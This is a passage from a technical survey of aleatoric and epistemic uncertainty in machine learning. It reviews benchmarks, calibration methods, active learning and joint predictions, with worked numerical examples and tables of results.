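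They also reject the common view that model uncertainty is negligible for networks flexible enough to represent any function. That view assumes that every relevant input is available and free of measurement error. A network that perfectly learns how the faulty readings relate to illness can still be wrong about how accurate readings relate to it.

Researchers also disagree about how to classify bias, the gap between the average prediction and the truth. Jiménez and colleagues count it as epistemic because a better model or training procedure could reduce it. Alamri and colleagues treat it as a check against reality rather than a kind of uncertainty. Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) argue in *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* for a third kind, uncertainty about the domain.

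The two parts may depend on each other even when they add up. If someone estimates an average from four measurements, the variance of the estimate is a quarter of the noise variance, so raising the noise variance from 4 to 16 also raises the estimation variance from 1 to 4. The variances still add, but the widths of intervals don't. Kirchhof and colleagues quote Gruber's team making a similar point about the prediction interval of a linear model, which can't be split into noise and estimation error that add up to the whole.

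### Uncertainty as the cost of the best decision

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that two words can't express everything researchers use them to mean. They find that "aleatoric" has referred to four quantities that are equal only in special cases: the spread in the training data, the spread in the test data, the average entropy of the networks in a model distribution, and the entropy left in the forecast after unlimited data.

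Their alternative starts with a decision and a loss for each possible result. Uncertainty is the loss that the decision-maker expects from the best available action, given current beliefs. As with scoring rules, squared error gives the variance and logarithmic loss gives the entropy. But the decision need not be a forecast, and other decisions give other measures.

Suppose a market trader consults the second weather forecaster, whose chances of rain were 10, 20 and 40 per cent with posterior weights of 31, 49 and 20 per cent. Covering the stall costs £2, and rain on an uncovered stall costs £10. Leaving it uncovered has an expected cost of about £2.08, so the trader covers it, and the uncertainty is £2. With unlimited records of comparable days, the trader would know the true chance. If it were 10 per cent, the trader would leave the stall uncovered at an expected cost of £1. At 20 or 40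 per cent, the best action would still cost £2. The weighted average of these costs is about £1.69, so the data would reduce the uncertainty by £0.31.

If rain cost only £3, the trader would leave the stall uncovered whichever of the three chances were true. More records would not change the decision, so the reducible uncertainty would be zero, even though the posterior is the same. Mutual information would not change either, because it doesn't depend on the trader's costs.

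Bickford Smith and colleagues divide total uncertainty into an irreducible part, which is expected to remain after unlimited new data, and a reducible part, which those data would remove. The division depends on the loss, how the model learns from data, and which data the learner collects. In Young's noiseless problem, with logarithmic loss and exact Bayesian learning, the reducible part is zero if the learner collects examples only at X = 0 and one bit if it also samples X = 1. The choice of data stops mattering only under strict conditions, such as a model class that contains the truth, exact Bayesian updating, and examples from across the whole input space.

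Nobody has unlimited data, so Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend paying less attention to this division and estimating how much a realistic amount of new data would help. That estimate still requires predicting the new data, usually with the same model whose uncertainty is in question. They also warn that a model's own uncertainty does not reliably show whether its predictions are accurate, so users need to test it against outside data.

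### What the BALD score estimates

In active learning, mutual information is called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), and the system requests labels for the inputs with the highest scores. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that the score is only an estimate, and often a poor one, of the uncertainty that more data would eventually remove, though researchers often treat the two as equal.

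The coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 shows why. Before the first toss, the total uncertainty is one bit and the BALD score is 0.279 bits. After unlimited tosses, the forecast matches the coin's true bias. If the coin is fair, one bit of uncertainty remains, so the tosses have removed none. If its chance of heads is 0.9, they have removed 0.531 bits, and if it always lands heads, they have removed the full bit. The BALD score is the average reduction over all the biases the forecaster considers possible, and it may be far from the reduction for the actual coin.

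The actual reduction can also be negative. After one toss that lands heads, the forecast for heads is two thirds, with an entropy of 0.918 bits, and the BALD score is 0.197 bits. If the coin is fair, further tosses will eventually raise the entropy to one bit.

Bickford Smith and colleagues measured this error with 1 to 1,000 observations, using simple models whose posterior they could calculate exactly. The error came from the models' poor predictions of future data and shrank with more observations. In some earlier experiments with larger models, the BALD score was less accurate than assuming that more data would remove all the uncertainty.

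Even so, BALD chose better training examples than total entropy did in their active-learning comparisons. They suggest that it works because it estimates a different quantity more accurately: how much the next label will reduce the model's uncertainty about its parameters. For the untossed coin, this estimate is exactly right, because heads and tails would each reduce the entropy of the forecaster's beliefs about the bias by 0.279 bits, whatever the true bias is. Active learning usually collects only a few labels at a time, so the short-term gain matters more than the long-term one.

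### The case for keeping the distinction

Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier (2026) defend the distinction in *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning*. According to Alamri and colleagues, the paper attributes the problems to the limits of current mathematical frameworks, not to the distinction itself.

The critics' own examples support much of this defence. Young calls the bit at X = 1 epistemic because someone who knew J would not have it. That reasoning relies on the distinction between chance and lack of knowledge, and it doesn't need to mention more data. *JUCAL* defines the terms in the same way, by the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the exact distribution of outcomes. Under this definition, the two-region problem is an ordinary case of epistemic uncertainty, and the misfit of a straight line doesn't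 count as noise. The die isn't a counterexample either, as long as the inputs stay fixed.

The active-learning results also support separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Total entropy stays high for an input whose labels are random, no matter how many of those labels the model has seen. BALD subtracts the estimated noise from total entropy, and it led to better models in Bickford Smith's comparisons, so the subtraction can be useful even when the resulting number is inaccurate.

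Kirchhof and colleagues criticise the strict two-way split, but they would also keep the terms. They suggest writing aleatoric and epistemic "uncertainties", in the plural, and stating each time exactly what the term covers and what the estimate is for.

The defence succeeds only if researchers stop defining the two kinds by whether more data would reduce them. Even then, a definition based on the true distribution of outcomes doesn't help anyone measure that distribution. A hospital can't tell from the definition how much of a scan's uncertainty is noise. If the model's epistemic uncertainty is high, the hospital still has to find out whether more scans from the same machine would reduce it or it needs scans from a different one.

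## How well the estimates separate in practice

If a method separates the two kinds of uncertainty, its aleatoric and epistemic estimates should still be related, because a network learns less from noisy data, but they should not simply rise and fall together. The average of n outcomes with noise of standard deviation s has a standard error of s/√n, so a region with five times the noise needs 25 times as many examples to give an equally precise average.

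Researchers usually compare estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty by rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the inputs in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Entanglement is the dependence between the estimates beyond the dependence between the true quantities, which is unknown for real data. For example, a correlation of 0.5 between the estimates suggests entanglement if the true correlation is 0.1, but not if the true correlation is also 0.5.

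### Twelve methods on ImageNet

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi and colleagues tested 18 methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They started each method from the same type of pretrained network and trained it for 50 passes through the data. Twelve methods give a distribution over class probabilities, so the researchers could apply the entropy split to them.

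For all twelve, the rank correlation between average entropy and mutual information was between 0.78 and 0.99. On the smaller CIFAR10 photographs, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. A related split based on Bregman divergences gave similar results. Adding more epistemic uncertainty to the data lowered the correlation only slightly.

Some of this correlation is real, because ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous photographs than clear ones, so networks get less training on the ambiguous ones. To find out how much, Mucsányi and colleagues used a version of ImageNet in which several people had labelled each photograph. They took the entropy of those labels as the true aleatoric uncertainty and correlated it with the networks' epistemic estimates. This correlation was at most 0.45, so they attributed the rest of the original correlation to the formulas. The 0.45 limit is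 uncertain because the epistemic estimates still come from the networks. Random errors in those estimates would make it too low, and noise leaking into them would make it too high.

They got a much lower correlation, 0.15, by pairing two specialised estimators: the entropy of an ordinary network's class probabilities, and the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far a photograph's features lie from the clusters of training photographs.

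A low correlation between the two estimates is not enough, because random numbers would also have a correlation near zero with any noise estimate. Each estimate also has to measure its own kind of uncertainty. Almost every method's best score had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with the entropy of the human labels. Ties in those labels make a correlation of 1 impossible, but there is still room for improvement. The Mahalanobis scores had no correlation with the human labels, as expected of a purely epistemic measure, and were the best at telling corrupted photographs from clean ones. But the Mahalanobis method was the only one trained on corruptions of that severity, and it lost its lead when the researchers increased the severity by one level.

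### A benchmark with known answers

To know the true uncertainties, researchers have to control how the data arise. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, a benchmark from August 2026, Wizgall and colleagues kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but replaced the outcomes. The inputs include measurements of wine, concrete and abalone. For each task, the researchers took these steps:

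1. Draw a function at random from a known prior.
2. Add noise whose variance at every input is also known.
3. Give the method a training sample from the result.
4. Apply Bayes' rule to the same prior and the same sample, and store 1,000 functions from the posterior.

Step 4 uses the same prior that generated the data, so the posterior is correct apart from errors in sampling from it. As a check, the researchers found that the true function fell inside the posterior's 90 per cent interval 90 per cent of the time. They used three kinds of prior (Gaussian processes, sums of decision trees and small neural networks) and four patterns of noise. In half of the tasks, the training sample excluded the outermost fifth of the inputs. With ten repeats, there were 3,120 tasks.

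They also had to decide what a method's epistemic uncertainty ought to be. Their answer is posterior risk, the expected loss of the network's actual prediction, averaged over all the functions that remain plausible given the training data. For squared error it has three terms:

posterior risk = noise variance + variance of the plausible functions + (prediction − average of the plausible functions)²

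The noise variance is the aleatoric uncertainty, and the other two terms sum to the epistemic uncertainty. Wizgall and colleagues call the last term the deployment gap. Suppose the noise variance at some input is 4, the plausible functions average 12 with a variance of 1, and the network predicts 10. The deployment gap is then 4, the epistemic uncertainty is 5 and the total is 9. If every member of an ensemble predicts 10, the variance split estimates the epistemic uncertainty as zero rather than 5.

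Another option is to measure the squared distance from the prediction to the true function, which is close to the excess error that DEUP predicts. If the true value happened to be 10, this distance would be zero, but the network would have been right by luck, and the training data could not have shown that it was right. Posterior risk never falls below the variance of the plausible functions, which is 1 here. But this risk depends on a prior, so nobody can calculate it for real data without assuming one.

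The researchers compared the estimates from 17 methods with these targets. The estimates' rank correlation with the truth ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. The two methods that did best on both were a version of SNGP that also predicts noise and a pair of Gaussian processes, one for the function and one for the noise. DEUP and an evidential network did worst.

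Every method's epistemic estimate followed the variance of the plausible functions more closely than it followed posterior risk. This fits Jiménez and colleagues' objection that the spread of a model distribution leaves out bias. The ranking of the methods changed little with the noise pattern or input coverage, and somewhat more with the prior. Tree-based methods rose about four places when trees had generated the data, but the best and worst methods stayed the same.

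Because SNGP did well, the researchers tested whether its spectral normalisation would help other networks. For four methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single network's features, it raised the correlation between their estimates and posterior risk by about 0.1. It made almost no difference to deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, which rely on disagreement between predictions, and it made SWAG worse.

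### How much entanglement remains

Wizgall and colleagues knew the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties, so they could subtract the correlation between them from the correlation between the estimates. The noise variance and the variance of the plausible functions had an average rank correlation of 0.42. If epistemic uncertainty is defined as posterior risk, the true correlation is lower, between 0.14 and 0.31 depending on the method, because the deployment gap depends less on the noise. The table gives the difference under each definition, which is positive when the estimates are more strongly correlated than the true quantities.

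| Method | Correlation of the two estimates | Excess over the truth, variance of plausible functions | Excess over the truth, posterior risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| Laplace | 0.40 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| SNGP with noise output | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| SWAG | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.34 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
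| Evidential boosted trees | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |

Entanglement is mild for every method except the evidential trees when measured against the variance of the plausible functions, which most of these methods try to estimate, but all the methods are too entangled when measured against posterior risk. Low excess entanglement doesn't make an estimate accurate. The deep ensemble has less excess entanglement than SNGP under both definitions, but SNGP's estimates are closer to the truth.

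For regression, evidential methods calculate the epistemic estimate by dividing the aleatoric estimate by a further output, ν. If ν hardly varies, the two estimates must rank the inputs in the same order, as they did for the boosted trees. The data also don't determine ν. When the total variance is 10, a ν of 1 splits it into 5 aleatoric and 5 epistemic, while a ν of 4 splits it into 8 and 2. With the other outputs adjusted to match, both versions predict the same distribution of outcomes, so their likelihood is the same. The usual penalty then pushes ν down more strongly where the noise is high, so the epistemic estimate partly reflects noise in the data.

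Natural parameters, one of the remedies for poor noise estimates, can also increase entanglement. They raised the correlation between a deep ensemble's aleatoric and epistemic estimates from 0.36 to 0.53, possibly because the network then calculates its mean by multiplying one output by the predicted variance. Where the predicted noise is high, the same disagreement between ensemble members about that output would produce a larger disagreement about the mean. Dropout and SWAG didn't show the effect, and the researchers present the explanation as unproven.

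### Red wine as a test

Most studies don't have true values of epistemic uncertainty to compare their estimates with, so they use out-of-distribution detection as a test. Out-of-distribution inputs are unlike those in the training data. A method passes if its epistemic estimate is higher for these inputs than for familiar ones. Wizgall and colleagues checked this test against their benchmark by training each method on white wines and testing it on red ones, described by the same eleven chemical measurements.

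The best methods gave a random red wine a higher score than a random white one about 98 per cent of the time, and the ranking of the methods closely matched the benchmark. But measuring the distance to the training data did just as well, because red wines lie so far from white ones.

The researchers then kept only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, about 134 of each. The remaining reds differed in their combinations of features, such as low sulphur dioxide with high acidity. The ranking of the methods changed, and its agreement with the benchmark weakened or disappeared, depending on how the researchers defined true epistemic uncertainty. Deep ensembles now came first at 67 per cent, and the two best methods in the benchmark fell to 55 and 53 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

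For tasks with a Gaussian process prior, the researchers could calculate the true variance of the plausible functions exactly. It was about 1.36 times as high for these red wines as for the white ones. The corresponding ratio was 1.49 for the deep ensemble's estimates and 0.85 for SNGP's, so the ensemble responded to the unusual combinations and SNGP did not. Within the white-wine data, however, SNGP followed the true variance more closely, with a correlation of 0.76 against the ensemble's 0.37 when distance was held constant. Either version of the wine test therefore shows how well a method detects that particular change, but not how accurate its epistemic estimates are in general.

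Even perfect epistemic estimates would do badly on the harder version. The true variance ranked red wines above white only 64 per cent of the time, while a classifier trained on both colours did so 95 per cent of the time. The red wines were easy to recognise, but predictions for them were only slightly more uncertain than those for white wines.

The experiment covers one pair of datasets and few wines, so other changes could give other rankings. On the easy version, adding the aleatoric estimate to the epistemic one cut one Laplace variant's score from 95 to 62 per cent, which is a practical argument for separating the two kinds.

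### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Wizgall and colleagues conclude that entanglement is less severe than Mucsányi and colleagues reported, at least when the variance of the plausible functions serves as the truth. Subtracting the real correlation doesn't explain the difference, because the two teams put it at nearly the same level, 0.42 and at most 0.45. But the correlation between the estimates was at least 0.78 for every method on ImageNet, while in the newer benchmark it was at most 0.57 for every method except the boosted trees.

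The most obvious difference is that one benchmark covers classification and the other covers regression. A regression network has separate outputs for the mean and the variance, so ensemble members can disagree about the mean by the same amount whether the noise is high or low. In classification, the aleatoric and epistemic parts are both calculated from the same probabilities. Suppose the first class's lead over the second in raw score differs by one point between two ensemble members. If the average lead is zero, the members give the first class probabilities of 62 and 38 per cent, the average entropy (the aleatoric part) is 0.956 bits and the mutual information (the epistemic part) is 0.044 bits. If the average lead is 4 points, the probabilities are 97 and 99 per cent, and both parts shrink, to 0.139 and 0.003 bits, even though the members' leads still differ by one point.

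Part of that link is real, because the true class probabilities follow the same arithmetic. A high correlation on ImageNet may therefore result as much from the entropy measure as from the networks.

The amount of data also differs. The ImageNet networks had trained on a very large collection until they stopped improving, which leaves little epistemic uncertainty to detect. Mucsányi and colleagues name this as a limitation of their study. The newer benchmark used between 336 and 4,771 training examples and left some regions empty on purpose. Nobody has yet varied the type of outcome and the amount of data separately, so it is unclear which matters more. Each result can be right for its own setting, and a team that classifies images with a large network has more reason to expect the ImageNet result.

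### Medical images

Image segmentation gives every pixel a class, such as tumour or healthy tissue. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) combined four ways of modelling noise with five ways of treating epistemic uncertainty, including leaving it out. They tested the 19 workable combinations on lung scans, scans of throat tumours and photographs of the retina, each outlined by four or five specialists.

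Christensen and colleagues tested whether each estimate was best at the job theory assigns to it. The epistemic estimate should be better at detecting out-of-distribution images, and the aleatoric estimate at predicting where the specialists disagree. The expected estimate did better for most combinations and tasks. They turn the two estimates' scores into an index from −1 to 1, which is zero when the estimates do equally well. They warn that the index doesn't measure dependence directly, since the task or the size of the network can also affect it.

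Deep ensembles did best on most tasks, both in performance and on this index. An ensemble of five ordinary segmentation networks did best overall, ahead of more elaborate noise models. With the other epistemic methods, how well they detected unfamiliar images still depended on the choice of noise model, which would not happen if the aleatoric and epistemic estimates were separate.

In every combination with an epistemic component, the epistemic part was on average less than a fifth as large as the aleatoric part, even on out-of-distribution images. If the aleatoric part is 1, the total is below 1.2, so a map of total uncertainty looks almost the same as a map of noise. The researchers call this epistemic collapse. Multiplying the epistemic part by a constant before adding it didn't help.

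### Repeated answers from a language model

A language model picks each word at random according to the probabilities it predicts, so it can give different answers to the same question. A common way to estimate its uncertainty is to ask the question several times and measure how much the answers vary, but that variation mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose someone asks a model which city hosted the 2020 Summer Olympics, and then what year an obscure painter was born.

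The model has learned that the host was Tokyo and gives that answer every time. It hasn't learned the painter's year of birth, so half of its answers are 1841 and half are 1847. When asked for the capital of Georgia, it may answer Tbilisi half the time and Atlanta the other half, because the question doesn't specify the country or the American state. The entropy is one bit for both the painter and Georgia. The painter has only one year of birth, so that bit is epistemic. For Georgia, the model may have learned both capitals, and the bit comes from the question's wording.

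Sampling more answers from a single model doesn't help separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because all the answers come from one set of weights. The entropy split treats a single model as an ensemble with one member, so its mutual information is always zero and all its entropy counts as aleatoric. This hardly matters when every question has one right answer, since any variation in the answers must then reflect epistemic uncertainty. When questions are ambiguous, answers can also vary because more than one is right. Tomov and colleagues (2025) found that uncertainty estimators for language models did little better than chance on such questions.

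Comparing several separately trained models could in principle distinguish an ambiguous question from a lack of knowledge. If each model splits its probability between Tbilisi and Atlanta, the question is ambiguous, whereas high probabilities on a different year from each model indicate a lack of knowledge. But models trained on the same web pages may make the same mistake about the painter.

### Several labels for each input

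One remedy is to collect better evidence. In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a broken bone needs a cast. The scans to which the model assigns a probability of 50 per cent might all be truly ambiguous, or half might clearly show the need for a cast and half clearly not, but the model can't distinguish them. With one label per scan, half the labels are "cast" either way, so the model passes the usual calibration check, which compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies.

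A second doctor can show whether the scans are ambiguous or clear by labeling each one independently. The two doctors will disagree on about half of the scans if the scans are ambiguous, and on none if they are clear.

The same method works for cases in between. When a scan's true probability of "cast" is p, two independent labels differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the noise variance. If the doctors disagree about 18 per cent of the scans, the average noise variance is 0.09. The total variance for a 50 per cent prediction is 0.25, so the remaining 0.16 is epistemic. Two ensemble members that predict 0.9 and 0.1 give the same split, but here it comes from the labels rather than the members' own estimates.

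Ahdritz and colleagues generalise this to any number of labels. Their predictor outputs a mixture of distributions, such as "half of these scans have a probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1". It is higher-order calibrated if the scans that receive a given mixture have true probabilities in those proportions. They prove that the aleatoric estimate then equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty of those scans, whatever process produced the data. A simple way to calibrate the predictor is to group the inputs that receive the same prediction, collect several labels for each input and replace the prediction with the mixture found in those labels.

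With two classes, two labels per input are enough to split the variance. Recovering the whole mixture takes more labels, because the extra error from using k labels shrinks only in proportion to 1/√k. The number of inputs needed also grows quickly with the number of classes and labels. To keep the sampling error below 0.1 with 95 per cent probability, the paper's bound requires about 1,000 scans in each group for two classes and two labels, and almost 13 million for ten classes and ten labels.

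The guarantee holds only on average over a group of scans, so the estimate for any one scan may be wrong. It also applies only to inputs from the same source as the labelled ones, not to scans from a new type of machine. And some inputs can have only one label. A hospital can ask a second doctor to read an X-ray, but it can observe only once whether the patient recovers. Ahdritz and colleagues argue that no method can separate the two cases from single labels if the predictor can't tell the scans apart.

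### Recalibrating both parts

Most datasets have one label per input, and for these Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues propose a less demanding correction in *JUCAL*. The standard way to recalibrate a classifier is temperature scaling, which divides its raw scores by a constant. A constant above 1 makes every prediction less certain. But an ensemble may overestimate noise and underestimate epistemic uncertainty at the same time, and a single constant can't lower the noise estimate while raising the epistemic one.

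Their method uses two constants. The first, c₁, is a temperature for each member's scores and mainly changes the aleatoric part. The second, c₂, moves the members' scores further from their average or closer to it. If fₘ is a member's raw score for a class and f̄ is the average over the members, the new score is:

[f̄ + c₂(fₘ − f̄)] / c₁

Suppose that at one input, two members favour the first of two classes by 1 and 3 points. They give it probabilities of 73 and 95 per cent, an average of 84. Setting c₂ to 3 and leaving c₁ at 1 changes the leads to −1 and 5 points, and the average falls to 63 per cent. At another input, both members favour the class by 2 points and give it 88 per cent. c₂ changes nothing there because the members have no disagreement to stretch. The method tries many pairs of constants and keeps the pair with the lowest log loss on data that the members didn't train on.

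Heiss and colleagues tested it on ensembles of language models that other researchers had fine-tuned to classify text. On all twelve datasets, ensembles of 50 models had a lower log loss with the two constants than with ordinary temperature scaling or no recalibration. Ensembles of five with the two constants beat ensembles of 50 with ordinary scaling on most datasets, using about a tenth of the computation per prediction. Fitting the constants took a few minutes on an ordinary processor. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

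These results show better forecasts, but not necessarily a correct split. The log loss depends only on the average forecast. In the X-ray example, two members that both predict 50 per cent have the same average as two that predict 0 and 100, so both pairs get the same log loss on any single label. The constants have to come from comparing inputs where the members disagree a little with inputs where they disagree a lot.

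To check the split, the researchers compared ensembles trained on a tenth of the data with ensembles trained on all of it. With 50 members, the epistemic estimate fell with more data on all six text collections, while the aleatoric estimate usually showed no clear trend. Kendall and Gal found the same pattern for depth estimates. In both cases, nobody knew the true values, which weakens the evidence. The method also can't create disagreement between members, so if they all make the same mistake, their scores equal the average and changing c₂ has no effect.

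## What a single summed band leaves out

Even if a method estimates both kinds of uncertainty correctly, adding them into one band loses information. The band doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from noise, how the models' predictions are distributed, or whether errors at different inputs are correlated.

### How much is noise

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the models' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3. Variances add, so the total variance is 1.09 and the total standard deviation is 1.044. The variation between models is 30 per cent as large as the noise but widens the band by only 4.4 per cent.

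With noise of standard deviation s and model variation of standard deviation e, the total is √(s² + e²), or s√(1 + e²/s²). For a small number r, √(1 + r) is close to 1 + r/2. This gives:

total standard deviation ≈ s + e²/(2s)

The extra width is therefore about the model variance divided by twice the noise standard deviation. In the example, that is 0.09/2 = 0.045, close to the exact 0.044. Collecting enough data to halve the model standard deviation to 0.15 would reduce the total standard deviation from 1.044 to 1.011, narrowing the band by only 3 per cent.

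Noise of 1 and model variation of 0.3 give the same band as noise of 0.3 and model variation of 1, much as the five-member ensemble gave almost the same band at inputs A and B. Noise of 1.044 with no model variation also gives this band, so overestimating the noise by 4.4 per cent widens the band as much as model variation of 0.3 does.

Adding the standard deviations instead of the variances gives 1.3, which makes the band 25 per cent too wide. That sum would be correct only if the noise and the model error were perfectly correlated, but the noise in a new outcome doesn't depend on which model is right. If the total error follows a bell curve, the resulting two-standard-deviation band contains 98.7 per cent of outcomes instead of 95.4 per cent.

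The cause of uncertainty can also help predict whether an answer is correct. In *Looking at the posterior*, Linander, Balabanov and colleagues (2022) trained deep ensembles on handwritten digits and on greyscale photographs, then added black or white specks to the test images. They measured accuracy at each combination of total and epistemic uncertainty. On the photographs, the accuracy of their simplest networks varied mostly with total uncertainty. For networks with attention, a mechanism that weighs parts of an image against each other, accuracy rose as epistemic uncertainty fell. Among photographs with the same epistemic uncertainty, total uncertainty made no clear difference to these networks' accuracy.

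The pattern changed with the type of network and the dataset, so a team would have to measure it on its own labelled examples before relying on it. Linander and colleagues also used the pattern for active learning, where choosing images by the accuracy expected at each combination of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty worked better than choosing them by total or epistemic uncertainty alone.

### The shape of the disagreement

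If half the models predict +1 at some input and half predict −1, the band centres on 0. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the total standard deviation is 1.005, so a band of two standard deviations either side runs from −2.01 to 2.01. Yet about 95 per cent of outcomes lie within 0.2 of +1 or −1. A reader who assumes the band describes a bell curve would think 0 is the most likely outcome, although it is ten noise standard deviations from every model's prediction.

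A band from the 5th to the 95th percentile is narrower, running from about −1.13 to 1.13, but it still covers the empty middle. More noise fills in the gap between the two groups of outcomes, and the gap disappears once the noise standard deviation reaches 1. Outcomes near 0 are then the most common, although each model still predicts an average outcome of +1 or −1.

A pendulum can produce this kind of split from a single cluster of starting points. *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (Sale, Bülte and colleagues, 2026) simulates a pendulum with friction from 1,000 starting states drawn from a bell curve. When all the states were well below the speed needed to go over the top, the pendulums came to rest and the uncertainty shrank. When the states lay on both sides of that limit, some pendulums swung back and the rest went over, so the average of the two groups describes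 neither.

In that simulation the uncertainty was about the starting state. Sale and colleagues point out that uncertainty about a parameter can have a similar effect, because it can leave open whether a system will settle down, repeat a cycle or behave chaotically. A band around the average shows a wide range of values but doesn't show that the models predict different kinds of behaviour.

### How errors at different inputs are related

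Two model distributions can give identical bands at every input and still contain different functions. For example, one could contain only constants, f(x) = a, and the other only waves, f(x) = a cos x + b sin x, where a and b are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The average function is zero for both the constant functions and the waves. Both also have variance 1 everywhere, since the variance of the waves is cos²x + sin²x = 1. Adding the same noise to both leaves their bands identical.

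But f(π) equals f(0) for a constant function and −f(0) for a wave, because cos 0 is 1 and cos π is −1. If f is the height of a river above its normal level, and the river floods above 1, the band gives a 16 per cent chance of a flood at each input. The chance of at least one flood is also 16 per cent for the constant functions, because the river floods at both inputs or at neither. For the waves it is 32 per cent, because the river never floods at both.

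| | Constant functions | Waves |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation at every input | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation between f(0) and f(π) | 1 | −1 |
| Standard deviation of f(0) + f(π) | 2 | 0 |
| Chance that f(0) or f(π) exceeds 1 | 16% | 32% |
| Standard deviation of f(π/2) after an exact measurement of f(0) | 0 | 1 |

The last row matters for collecting data. Measuring a constant function at one input gives its value everywhere, while measuring a wave at 0 gives a but not b, so f(π/2) is as uncertain as before.

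Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020) study these correlations for regression in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*. For most neural networks, they estimate the correlations from sampled functions. At each of two inputs, they subtract the average prediction from each function's prediction. They then multiply each function's two differences, average these products over the functions, and divide by both standard deviations. A method that gives only a separate score for each input can't provide these products.

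Wang and colleagues use the correlations for active learning when a team already knows which predictions it will need. The most useful measurement is then one strongly related to those predictions, not necessarily one where uncertainty is highest. In their illustration, choosing points by uncertainty alone gave points near the edges of the input range. Choosing each point by how much it would reveal about the test inputs gave near-duplicates. Accounting for correlations between the candidate points as well gave a varied set close to the test inputs. Correlations could also let a team learn about an expensive experiment from a cheap one.

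### Joint predictions

A joint prediction is a probability distribution over the combined outcomes at several inputs. To calculate one from a distribution over models, we multiply each model's probabilities for the individual outcomes, then average the products over the models. Averaging before multiplying would treat the outcomes as independent.

A fair coin and a coin that is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed both have a 1/2 chance of heads on the next toss. The chance of ten heads in a row is 1/1,024 with the fair coin but 1/2 with the other, because its first toss settles the rest. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar pair of coins to show that single-input predictions can match when joint predictions differ.

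The difference affects which coin a player should toss. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes a player who can choose either coin for each toss and wants as many heads as possible. The best plan is to toss the unknown coin first, keep it if it lands heads and otherwise switch to the fair one. Over ten tosses, this gives ten heads half the time and an average of 4.5 the other half, or 7.25 overall. A player who considers only the chance of heads on the next toss has no reason to prefer either coin, and staying with one coin for all ten tosses gives an average of five.

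To test whether this matters for neural networks, Osband and colleagues generated two-class problems with true probabilities set by a randomly chosen network. Each problem had two input variables and between 1 and 1,000 training examples. They scored the methods on one input at a time and on ten inputs together. The score is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities to the predicted ones, so lower is better.

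| Method | Loss on one input | Loss on ten inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Variational inference | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods perform almost identically on single inputs. On ten inputs together, deep ensembles and dropout did no better than a single network, but hypermodels, ensembles with prior functions, and Markov chain Monte Carlo did much better. A hypermodel is a network that turns random numbers into the weights of another network. Prior functions are fixed random networks added to the members of an ensemble to keep the members' predictions different where there are few data. Markov chain Monte Carlo did best but took orders of magnitude more computation.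 In *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021), the epinet also matched other methods on single inputs and gave better joint predictions with less computation.

Osband and colleagues then tested all the methods except Markov chain Monte Carlo on a harder version of the coin game, with 1,000 possible actions. At each step, the program drew one function from the model distribution and took the action that this function rated highest. After 50,000 steps, methods with a lower ten-input loss had a smaller shortfall in reward compared with always taking the best action. The single-input loss was not significantly related to this shortfall.

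This evidence comes from a handful of methods on artificial problems. The decision rule also draws whole functions, so it favours methods that produce good ones. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes the benchmark as small-scale and artificial, meant as a sanity check. However, the ranking held up when Osband and colleagues changed the size and internal functions of the networks that generated the data.

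Wang and colleagues objected to scoring joint predictions by their likelihood because they found that the score depends too heavily on the single-input predictions. Wen and colleagues reply that an accurate joint distribution guarantees good decisions, while accurate single-input predictions do not. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) suggests that both sides have a point. It shows that ten random inputs usually have little relation to each other when there are many input variables. If each input is one of 1,000 different coins, for example, ten random picks include the same coin twice only about 4 per cent of the time. Without related inputs, the joint score adds little to the single-input scores.

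The problem appears even in simple models. With five or more input variables, a perfect predictor tested on 10,000 random inputs still had more than half the loss of one that always answered 50 per cent. Osband and colleagues therefore pick two inputs at random and draw all ten test cases from that pair, which guarantees repeats. Those ten cases were enough to separate the methods, including on real data, where the methods again performed similarly on single inputs. The researchers acknowledge that a method could do well on pairs and badly on larger sets. Wang and colleagues instead adjust every model's single-input predictions to match a reference before scoring, so that differences in the score come from the correlations.

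### Errors that repeat at every step

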